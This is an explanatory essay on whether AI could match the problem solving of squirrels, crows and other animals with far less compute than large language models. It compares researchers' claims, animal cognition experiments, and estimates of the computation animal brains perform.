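# Could AI match the problem solving of a squirrel or a crow with far less compute than large language models use?

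## The claim, who makes it, and the quantities needed to test it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often compare their machines with animals. A crow makes tools and a squirrel finds its way through a forest, both with small brains. In *AI*, an essay on the direction of the field, Song-Chun Zhu says a crow's brain uses 0.1 to 0.2 watts, though he gives no source. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train in data centres on thousands of processors that together draw many megawatts. Some researchers infer that an AI that learns from images, movement and reward instead of text could match an animal's problem solving on a small computer.

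A crow's brain and a data centre are not directly comparable. The brain controls one animal, while the data centre may be training a model that will later answer millions of people. Evolution had also shaped the crow's brain before it hatched. A fair comparison needs a few quantities.

### Compute and energy

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure a machine's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). A current AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A calculation of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take one such chip about 16,000 years, or 100,000 of them about 58 days, with no idle time.

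An LLM is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers split text into tokens, chunks of about a word or less, and have the network predict each token from those before it. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter to make the right token slightly more likely. After training on trillions of tokens, the network writes fluently. It then attempts tasks in a phase called reinforcement learning, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* describes a model trained this way on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Training compute is the total FLOP used in both phases.

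Developers then usually freeze the parameters. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next. Running compute is the FLOP/s that this process takes.

A rule of thumb ties both costs to size. A network spends about two FLOP per parameter on each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about six, because working out the adjustments takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction. Hence:

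- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- running compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per second

Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, a design called a "mixture of experts", and it produces more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's cloud, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model* (2026). Generating one stream of text at that speed takes about 4.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a twentieth of a single chip's theoretical maximum. Memory is the tighter limit, because the machine must still hold all 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 1.1 terabytes, more than the working memory of any laptop.

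Training takes far more compute than running the model. If a model of Ergo's shape were trained on 20 trillion tokens (a number assumed for illustration), the rule gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The stream of text just described would have to run for nearly 5,000 years to use as much.

The largest published estimate for any LLM is about 75 times higher still, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, an outside research group, made that estimate in 2025. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the training compute of their newest models, and the largest training runs of 2026 have quite possibly exceeded this figure. Even the model that Thinking Machines Lab markets as "Small" has 594 billion parameters, with 17 billion active at a time.

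Energy use has to be measured separately from computation, because two devices can do the same arithmetic with very different amounts of energy. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy, and energy is power multiplied by time. If Zhu's upper figure of 0.2 watts is right, a crow's brain uses about 17 kilowatt-hours in ten years, as much as a two-kilowatt kettle uses in under nine hours. The brain may draw little power because it computes little, in which case an ordinary small chip might do the same job. Or it may compute a great deal with very little energy per operation. An artificial crow would then need a large computer or a new kind of chip, and we could not estimate its electricity use from the bird's 0.2 watts.

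### Four claims

In experiments, animal-level problem solving means learning from few trials, handling new objects, combining several steps in sequence, remembering for a long time, and doing all this while controlling a body. People who say that AI could reach this level with little compute may mean any of four things.

The claim about running is that a finished system could act on small hardware, such as a laptop or a robot's onboard computer. It concerns only the FLOP/s and memory the system needs to run, not how the system was made.

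The training claim is that the system could also learn on small hardware. This is much stronger than claiming it could run on small hardware, because engineers can train a network in a data centre and then copy its parameters to a modest machine. The crow does not settle the training claim, because its genome supplies wiring, drives and learning rules in advance. What one crow learns between hatching and adulthood takes little compute, but the total for training depends heavily on whether you count the evolution that produced the genome.

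The energy claim is that such a system could use little energy. Crows prove that a physical object can solve problems this well on little energy, but a chip that imitates a brain's computation may not be as energy-efficient as a brain.

The near-human claim holds that an animal-level system would be most of the way to human-level intelligence. This is independent of how much compute such a system would need. Someone could accept the claim and think that matching a squirrel takes a supercomputer, or think that a phone is enough but that human-level intelligence would still be far off.

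### Squirrels, crows and cats

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, makes the plainest version of the claim that animal intelligence is close to human intelligence. In Patel's September 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that whoever understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and that language is a small veneer on the surface.

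Sutton's remark rests on a theory of learning. For him, an animal's life is one continuous stream of sensation, action and reward, and everything the animal knows is a prediction about that stream. He divides such a learner into four parts. Perception turns sensations into a sense of the present situation, a policy picks an action, a value function estimates how much reward lies ahead, and a transition model predicts what each action will bring about. The value function lets a distant goal shape individual steps. When a chess player captures a piece, the player's expectation of winning rises, and that rise reinforces the capture long before the game is over. In Sutton's view, LLMs learn from a record of what people did in a given situation, which no animal ever gets.

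This argument does not require small hardware. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is widely read as a case for methods that exploit growing computation over methods that build in human knowledge, and he expects learning from experience to scale further than LLMs do. (Separately, he thinks current methods generalise badly.) He does point to one large saving, which is that engineers could train one machine and copy the result into the next, whereas every child has to learn about the world from the beginning. Copying would spread the training compute over many machines, but it would not reduce the compute needed to train the first one.

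A squirrel keeps learning as it acts, so Sutton's example also makes training harder to separate from running. A machine built to his plan would keep learning too, because he thinks the world is too large for anyone to teach a machine everything it needs in advance. If the rule of thumb for LLMs applied to such a machine, acting on each observation and learning from it would take about three times the arithmetic of acting alone. So even the claim about running is harder to meet for a machine that keeps learning than for one with frozen parameters.

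Zhu, who taught for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, contrasts a parrot, which repeats phrases after hearing them often enough, with a crow of similar size, which solves problems. His example comes from a study by Yoshiaki Nihei and Hiroyoshi Higuchi of carrion crows in Japan, where people have watched the birds use cars to crack nuts since the 1990s. As Zhu tells it, a crow finds a nut too hard to open and tries dropping it from a height, but the shell doesn't break. It then lays the nut on a road, where passing cars crush the shell, but the traffic makes the kernel dangerous to fetch. The crow watches a junction and finds that cars stop at certain times. It perches on a wire above a pedestrian crossing, drops the nut, waits for a car to break it, and walks out to eat when the lights stop the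 traffic. In his account, the crow had no labelled examples or teacher, and it couldn't learn by being hit, because that could kill it.

The story is weaker evidence than Zhu takes it to be. He credits the bird with grasping the causal relations among lights, cars and pedestrians, but a crow that had only learned to wait until the cars stood still, or had copied an older crow, would look the same to an observer. Zhu himself calls the comparison a metaphor.

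Song-Chun Zhu draws a research programme from the crow's example. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2020), of which he is the last author, describes current practice as "big data for small tasks", meaning that developers train a network on masses of examples and get a classifier that does one thing. It proposes "small data for big tasks", in which a single system acquires enough common sense to handle many problems after little training. This common sense covers what objects are for, how physics constrains them, what other agents intend, what causes what, and which outcomes are worth having.

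This is close to the training claim, but not the same. Small data means high sample efficiency, or good performance from little experience, and a learner can achieve that while still using a lot of compute if it processes each experience at length. Zhu also concedes the point about evolution. He divides biological learning into billions of years of natural selection, the inheritance of culture, and the decades of an individual life, and notes that AI research usually considers only the last. He asks whether natural selection amounts to big data, but leaves the question open.

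His later statements do discuss computing power. In CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a translated interview from a Georgetown University research centre, he urges China to explore alternatives to the data- and compute-heavy LLMs of the United States. He also complains that an American "narrative" presents data, compute and chips as barriers that other countries cannot cross, so his argument is about national strategy as well as science. In March 2025 he was still comparing LLMs to parrots and general intelligence to crows, in a magazine feature that his own institute supported and that BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reprints. He is more direct about energy, writing that the low power of brains shows chip designers what is possible. That is a sound argument that such low-power hardware is possible, but it leaves open whether anyone knows how to build it.

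Yann LeCun usually compares AI to a cat. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes him as well known for arguing that LLMs cannot reach a cat's level of intelligence. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the missing piece is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next if a system takes a given action. A system with a good world model can plan by testing actions in the model before taking them. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

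By July 2026, LeCun had switched his comparison from cats to children. At a conference in Paris, he argued that a child learns more about how things work just by looking around than any chatbot learns from the whole written internet (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Zhu reads the same facts in almost the opposite way, holding that a crow succeeds on little data, whereas LeCun thinks a child has taken in a great deal through the eyes. If LeCun is right, a machine that learns as animals do may have to process vast amounts of video, and training it could take a lot of compute.

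LeCun's company, AMI Labs, gives no sign of planning to use little compute. It raised $1.03 billion in 2026 at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, and Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists the cost of compute among the uses of the money. The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the work starts with fundamental research and contrasted it with start-ups that release a product in three months. LeCun's stated aim, quoted in Fortune (2025), is to build systems that understand the physical world, keep a persistent memory, reason and plan long sequences of actions. AMI Labs says on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." These claims are about which kinds of data and model are right, and they set no limit on compute. LeCun also does not share Sutton's confidence about the remaining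 distance to human intelligence. At Brown he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to it.

Three people supply the animal examples most often used to illustrate the claim that such an AI could run on far less compute, but they offer little direct argument for it. Forecasts about small hardware come from others, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

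### The case against animals as a target

Patel raised the main objection with Sutton during their interview. He argued that no animal has gone to the Moon or made a semiconductor, so a field that wants to do such things should study what sets humans apart. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic involve too many steps for any one person to reason out, so each generation has to copy its elders. If so, much of human ability comes from accumulated culture, and a system that learns from human text starts with a large share of that culture. Sutton accepted this account but thought culture was a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

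An LLM-based system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time of the interview. Mediasat reports that Ergo, also LLM-based, built a playable chess program, including a computer opponent, from a single prompt. Someone who wants software or proofs would gain little from an artificial squirrel, even if it used far less compute. Sutton's description of LLMs as mimics of people fits the first phase of their training better than the reinforcement learning that now follows it. His reply to the Olympiad result is that mathematics differs from the physical world, because a mathematician can compute the consequences of an assumption but the consequences of an action have to be learned.

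Patel conceded in return that all mammals can keep learning throughout their lives and current AI systems cannot, although those systems do mathematics that almost no animal can. The two men recognised this as Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

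## What squirrels, crows and bees have been shown to do

Sutton, Zhu and LeCun use animals as illustrations, but none of them specifies exactly what a machine would have to do to match one. Controlled experiments give a clearer target, because the researchers know roughly what experience an animal has had, count its attempts and change one feature of a task at a time. Some results are impressive, but the samples are small and many of the animals fail.

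### Crows

New Caledonian crows use sticks in the wild to get food out of holes. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether eight wild-caught adults could make a kind of tool they had never seen. On their first trial, all eight used a 15 cm wooden rod to slide food along a track inside a transparent box until it fell out of the side. The researchers then replaced the rods with 8 cm pieces, some solid and some hollow, which fitted into one another but were each too short to reach the food.

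Four of the eight crows joined two pieces and got the food within six trials of at most 12 minutes each. They had handled the pieces for four to six minutes in total, and had made 0, 3, 7 and 10 failed attempts to join them. The other four kept poking with pieces that were too short.

The researchers tested whether the crows joined pieces to reach food or simply because they liked pushing one thing into another. They placed the food either at the usual distance or close enough to reach with a single piece, with 12 trials of each. The four successful birds started with a joined tool in 79% of the trials that needed one and in 29% of those that did not, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of them individually. Three birds then received even shorter pieces and had to join at least three to reach the food. One of them, Mango, tried to add a third piece from the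 first trial and had a usable three-piece tool by the fourth. He also made three tools of four pieces and used two of them. The other two birds never tried to add a third piece.

Crows can also use separate tools one after another. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues tested seven captive birds on tasks that needed up to three tools in sequence (*Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, 2009). They warned that several mental processes could produce the same behaviour.

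Another set of experiments is based on Aesop's fable of the thirsty crow that drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014), Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues floated meat out of reach in a tube and let six wild New Caledonian crows choose which objects to drop or which tube to drop them into. These crows are not known to drop stones into water in the wild, so the researchers first trained them to drop stones down a dry tube. The experiment therefore tested the birds' choices, not whether they could invent the method. Each bird had 20 trials per task, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

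| Choice | Crows tested | Drops that went the useful way |
|---|---|---|
| Tube of water or tube of sand | 6 | 76% |
| Sinking or floating objects | 6 | 88% |
| Solid or hollow objects | 5 | 89% |
| High or low water level | 4 | 87% |
| Narrow or wide tube | 5 | 39% |
| U-shaped tube with a hidden connection | 4 | 49% |

The crows learned part of this during the test. In the water-level task, every bird began by dropping at least three objects into the useless tube and settled on the right tube between the sixth and eleventh trials. But when choosing between solid and hollow objects, no bird picked a hollow one on its first trial.

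The 39% for the narrow tube understates the crows' performance, because a bird that started with the wide tube needed about seven objects to reach the meat instead of two. The crows chose the narrow tube for their first drop in 56% of trials, which is no better than guessing, and they did not improve over 20 trials. In the U-tube task, stones dropped into one of two outer tubes raised the water in a middle tube through a pipe hidden under the table. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows expected water to behave in a certain way and could not learn a rule that contradicted this expectation, but they also say that a bird may find it hard to watch two tubes at once.

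Later that year, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, changed the apparatus and found the first evidence that a non-human animal could solve the U-tube task and tell tubes of different volume apart. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to the equipment, and some of the successes may have been too. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, a comparison with children, found that crows' existing preferences for certain objects affected their choices, while children's did not. A crow that preferred heavy or solid objects would score well on two of the tasks above.

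### Squirrels

Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) had free-ranging fox squirrels jump from artificial branches of different stiffness, in *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*. A squirrel that walks further out has a shorter gap to cross, but takes off from a part of the branch that bends more. When choosing where to take off, the squirrels gave flexibility about six times as much weight as the length of the gap, according to Science News Explores' *Squirrels use parkour tricks to leap from branch to branch*.

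Five squirrels then faced bendier branches and a wider gap. None fell, but most landed badly at first, catching the landing peg with their front paws and swinging round it. Within five trials they had corrected the error by changing their take-off speed (Science News, *Squirrels use parkour tricks when leaping from branch to branch*). They learned very quickly, but they had been jumping between real branches all their lives and only had to adjust a skill they already had.

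The best evidence for memory comes from five captive grey squirrels. In *How to stay perfect*, Chow, Lea and colleagues (2017) gave them a puzzle box they had last seen 22 months earlier. Ten levers ran through the box, and five of them held a hazelnut. To make a nut drop, a squirrel had to push the end of the lever nearer the nut or pull the end farther from it. The squirrels typically took 8 seconds per nut when they first used the box and 2 seconds by the end of training. On the first trial after the 22-month break, they took 3 seconds.

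Six days after this memory test, the researchers swapped the box for one of a different shape and colour that worked the same way. The squirrels took longer to approach it (23 seconds instead of 11), so they evidently noticed that it was new, but 93% of their actions on the levers in the first trial were of the effective kind. Chow and colleagues had no comparison group of squirrels without lever experience, so it is unclear how much of this success was due to the new box being easy.

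Squirrels also have to keep track of food they bury. Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*, gave 45 wild fox squirrels 16 nuts each, of four species, and mapped where they buried them. Squirrels that had to return to the same spot for every nut buried each species in a separate area, even when the nuts came in a mixed order. Others, which received each new nut where they had just buried the last one, did not sort by species and mostly avoided places they had recently used. Sorting might make nuts easier to remember, as grouping helps rats in mazes, but the experiment did not test whether squirrels found sorted nuts more reliably. The evidence that squirrels remember where they buried nuts comes from older work, including a 1991 study of grey squirrels by Jacobs and Liman.

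### Bumblebees

A bumblebee's brain is a tiny fraction of the size of a crow's, so studying bees helps test how large a brain such feats need. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box that opens in two steps. A bee must first push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab, which turns the lid and uncovers sugar solution.

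Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. Even the bees that the researchers were training as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until they found a temporary reward under it. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for at most about 13 hours of foraging. Five of the 15 learned to open the box by themselves, although nobody had rewarded them for moving the blue tab.

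All five had followed a demonstrator that squeezed between the two tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned the task. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing turns two steps into almost one, and that a bee following closely behind squeezes through too, without having to imitate anything. In their earlier experiment, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023), some bees had opened a one-step box without a demonstrator. Bees therefore seem able to cope with a strange object despite their very small brains, and the difficulty of the two-step box seems to come from its unrewarded first step.

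### Did the ravens plan?

Ravens can take a first step that brings no immediate reward, but how they do it is disputed. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught five ravens to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Later the ravens had to pick the useful object from among three useless ones, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They could use the object only after 15 minutes or, in one series, 17 hours. In another series the choice included a small treat that the bird could eat at once, which lowered the success rate from guessing to 20%. The ravens still took the stone or the cap more than 70% of the time, according to National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017). Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan, and that planning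 evolved separately in birds and apes.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, reproduced most of these results with a rule that never imagines the future. His simulated raven stores two kinds of number. The first, v(S→B), is the value of taking action B in situation S. The second, w(S), is the value of being in situation S at all. Each situation also has a fixed inborn value u, which is high for food and zero for a bottle cap. When action B in situation S leads to a new situation S′, both stored numbers move towards the worth of S′:

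- change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]
- change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α sets how much the values change. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value, so the simulated raven usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another. Lind set α to 0.2, β to 1, the value of good food to 6 and the value of the small treat to 2.

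Suppose the raven picks up a cap, meets a person, hands over the cap and eats. If w starts at zero, and we ignore a small cost that Lind attaches to each action, the learning goes like this:

1. On the first trial, food follows the meeting with the person, so the value of that meeting rises from 0 to 1.2. The cap is still worth nothing.
2. On the second trial, picking up the cap leads to a meeting now worth 1.2, so the cap's own value rises to 0.24.
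3. On the third trial it reaches 0.62, and after 35 trials, the number in the ravens' cap training, about 5.98. The cap is now worth almost as much as the food.

The value of the action "take the cap" ends up at almost the same figure. The value of taking a useless object falls from 1 to about 0.3 after five unrewarded tries. With these values, the formula predicts that the raven will choose the cap over three useless objects about 99% of the time, and about 97% of the time when the small treat is added. A wait of 17 hours makes no difference, because these values are long-term memories. The bird is only picking the option with the highest stored value, even though it looks patient and far-sighted.

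Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the procedure. They closely matched the real ravens in the cap task and did somewhat worse in the stone task, which had far less training. He thinks the real birds had a head start because they were raised by people and used to experiments. When he removed w and left only the first equation, the simulated ravens came to prefer the small treat, so the match with real ravens depends on the value passed back from food to cap. The same settings also gave lower scores for an older experiment on apes, as in the real data. These results show that the rule could explain the ravens' choices, but not that a raven's brain uses it.

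Osvath and Kabadayi, in reply to earlier critics, had defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot perceive, in an area for which evolution has not prepared it. Trading caps fits the second half of that definition well, since ravens do not barter in the wild. But Lind points out that his simulated raven also meets the definition. To rule out his explanation, defenders need a task that stored values alone cannot solve.

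Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, came closer to one. Their crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. A crow could work out from the apparatus which tool it would need, but a crow that relied on a fixed ranking of objects could not use that information. The paper concludes that the crows planned for specific events. Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf, who co-wrote it, had earlier criticized the raven study. An associative learner could still pass if it stored a separate value for each object after seeing each apparatus, but it would need training on every pairing.

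Lind's rule has more trouble explaining the joined tools, because a crow cannot have stored a value for joining two pieces before it has ever done so. The rule could still work if a bird first joined two pieces by accident, perhaps while probing a hollow one, since the crows had just learned that long sticks bring food and would have valued the joined stick at once. Von Bayern and colleagues thought such an accident unlikely. The birds were interested in the box rather than the hollow pieces, they pushed the parts together with one or a few steady movements unlike their usual rapid probing, and they carried every finished tool straight to the food. I don't think the matter is settled, and the researchers themselves say that the mental processes remain opaque.

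### What this means for computing cost

If Lind is right about the ravens, the decision itself takes very little computation. His version of the cap task has five actions and six things to perceive, and needs at most 36 stored numbers and a few sums at each step. But Lind supplies "cap" and "person" as ready-made labels, and assumes that the bird already knows how to move around and hold things. A real raven has to recognise the cap by sight and carry it in its beak, which may well take most of the computation.

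A rule that needs little compute is also narrow. It works only after rewards have passed value back along a path the animal has already taken, so it doesn't help when a bird meets an object for the first time. Predicting the result of an untried action takes something like LeCun's world model, and a system that compares many imagined actions has to run such a model many times before it moves. If an animal's success has a simpler explanation, a smaller computer could reproduce it, but that copy could do less on other tasks.

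### A yardstick in five parts

The experiments support all five parts of the earlier definition of animal-level problem solving, whichever explanation of the behaviour is correct.

| Part | What a machine would have to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few trials | Correct an error or learn a preference within about 5 to 20 attempts | Squirrels' landings (Hunt and colleagues); crows' choice of water level (Jelbert and colleagues) |
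| New objects | Use unfamiliar things, or apply an old solution to a device that looks different | Joined tools (von Bayern and colleagues); the second puzzle box (Chow and colleagues) |
| Several steps | Complete two to four actions when only the last brings a reward | Three- and four-piece tools (von Bayern and colleagues); tools used in sequence (Wimpenny and colleagues) |
| Long retention | Repeat a solution after nearly two years without practice | Lever box after 22 months (Chow and colleagues) |
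| Control of a body | Do all this with limbs, a beak or paws, on surfaces that move | Leaps from bending branches (Hunt and colleagues) |

No single species passed all five parts in these experiments, so a machine that did would outdo any of these animals. It would not need to succeed every time, though, because the animals didn't. Half the crows never joined two pieces, only one crow made a tool from three, and two-thirds of the bees failed to learn from their demonstrators. The trial counts also leave out everything the animals experienced before the test. The crows that joined tools were at least three years old, and the squirrels tested on the lever box were about six. A machine that starts from nothing has not had years to learn what a stick or a lever is.

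## Estimating the computation in an animal's brain

Whether a laptop could run an AI that meets this standard depends partly on how much computation the animals' brains do. Researchers estimate this as the number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do the same job as the neurons, because neurons don't perform floating-point operations that could be counted directly.

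Carlsmith (2020) addressed this question for humans in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method also works for any other brain with a known neuron count. It estimates an amount of computation that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer.

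### Four numbers multiplied together

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through contacts called synapses. Each signal pushes the voltage across the cell's membrane up or down, by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a short electrical pulse that travels to the synapses it forms with other cells. Carlsmith counts the spikes that arrive at synapses and gives each one a cost:

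FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The neuron count is the most reliable of the four estimates. The usual figure for a grey squirrel is about 450 million. For the rook, a close relative of the carrion crows that crack nuts in Japan, AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) gives 1.5 billion. Brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the relationship between a brain structure's mass and its number of neurons differs between rodents and primates. Birds pack their neurons more tightly than either. A grey parrot's brain weighs 8.8 grams and an owl monkey's 15.7 grams, yet each has about 1.5 billion neurons. Some of these counts come from only one or two brains.

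Carlsmith uses the textbook range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The upper end is probably too high for a squirrel. Pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cerebral cortex, typically have thousands of synapses, but most of a mammal's neurons are outside the cerebrum. Those in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, are mostly small granule cells with far fewer synapses. Most of a bird's neurons are in the forebrain, so a crow's lead over a squirrel in synapses is probably larger than its threefold lead in neurons.

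Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of brain computation used that rate as an average. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all lower the estimated energy per spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Lennie's limits are based on the energy available to the human brain, and the limits for a squirrel or crow may differ.

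The number of operations needed to model each spike is the least certain figure in the estimate. The simplest model adds the strength of the spike's synapse to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one addition. The actual effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model this. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure, to cover things he may have missed. The arithmetic can be low-precision, because a synapse seems to have only a limited number of distinguishable strengths.

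| Running total | Grey squirrel | Crow (using the rook's count) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁹ |
| Synapses, at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron | 4.5 × 10¹¹ to 4.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹² to 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Spikes at synapses per second, at 0.1 to 1 each | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ to 4.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| FLOP/s, at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ to 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

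Each range spans a factor of 10,000, with a factor of 100 from the computation per spike and a factor of 10 each from the number of synapses and the firing rate. A brain would be at either extreme only if all three numbers were at the same end of their ranges. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the squirrel and 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the crow.

For a human brain, the same method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Other researchers scale up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job takes about 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because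 the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The formula leaves out the process by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But many simulations recalculate each neuron's state a thousand or more times a second, whereas a typical synapse receives at most about one spike in that time. The cost then depends on how detailed the model of the neuron is. Multiplying Carlsmith's figures for one neuron by the animals' neuron counts gives the following:

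| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Grey squirrel | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Izhikevich's model, which uses two equations | 13,000 | 5.9 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10¹³ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions | 1.2 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 20 billion | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

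The first three models cover almost the same range as the count of spikes, so including them would roughly double the estimate. Including the fourth would raise it so much that an artificial squirrel would need about 9,000 current AI chips and could not run on a small computer.

David Beniaguev and colleagues described that fourth model in a 2020 preprint. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. A good match took seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a single layer of 128 units was enough. These receptors make the effect of one input depend on what else has recently arrived nearby, so each dendrite (one of the branching fibres that collect a neuron's inputs) can do some processing of its own.

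Carlsmith finds the result suggestive but does not rely on it. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might work. Theirs had to reproduce both the cell's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, which may be more precision than a brain needs. Something can also be hard to predict without computing anything useful, as a hurricane is. Earlier studies had used much less computation. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to capture 94% of the variation in a detailed model of a neuron, and a single layer captured 82%.

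Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs Anthropic, suggested a general reason to expect modest compute requirements. Dendrites branch like a tree, so a neuron cannot have more processing units than it has inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and uses 10 FLOP to decide whether to fire, 1,010 in total. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and make their own 10-FLOP decision, and the neuron then combines their outputs in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120. Even one decision per input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

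This argument assumes that the model processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's count includes computation only when a spike arrives, which is much rarer. Adding the evaluation of a few hundred branches every millisecond could raise that smaller count a hundredfold or more.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, in which researchers would try to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

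### The pocket calculator

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for lower figures. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a machine that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.) Byrnes points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few processor steps, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more work.

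Byrnes thinks an estimate that counts computation for every synapse is like the simulated calculator. In his view, an engineer who understood what the brain's learning algorithms do could write them directly for a chip, perhaps with 100 times less computation, though he acknowledges that he doesn't justify that number. He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced it faithfully needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s played the same games well enough by imitating the console less exactly.

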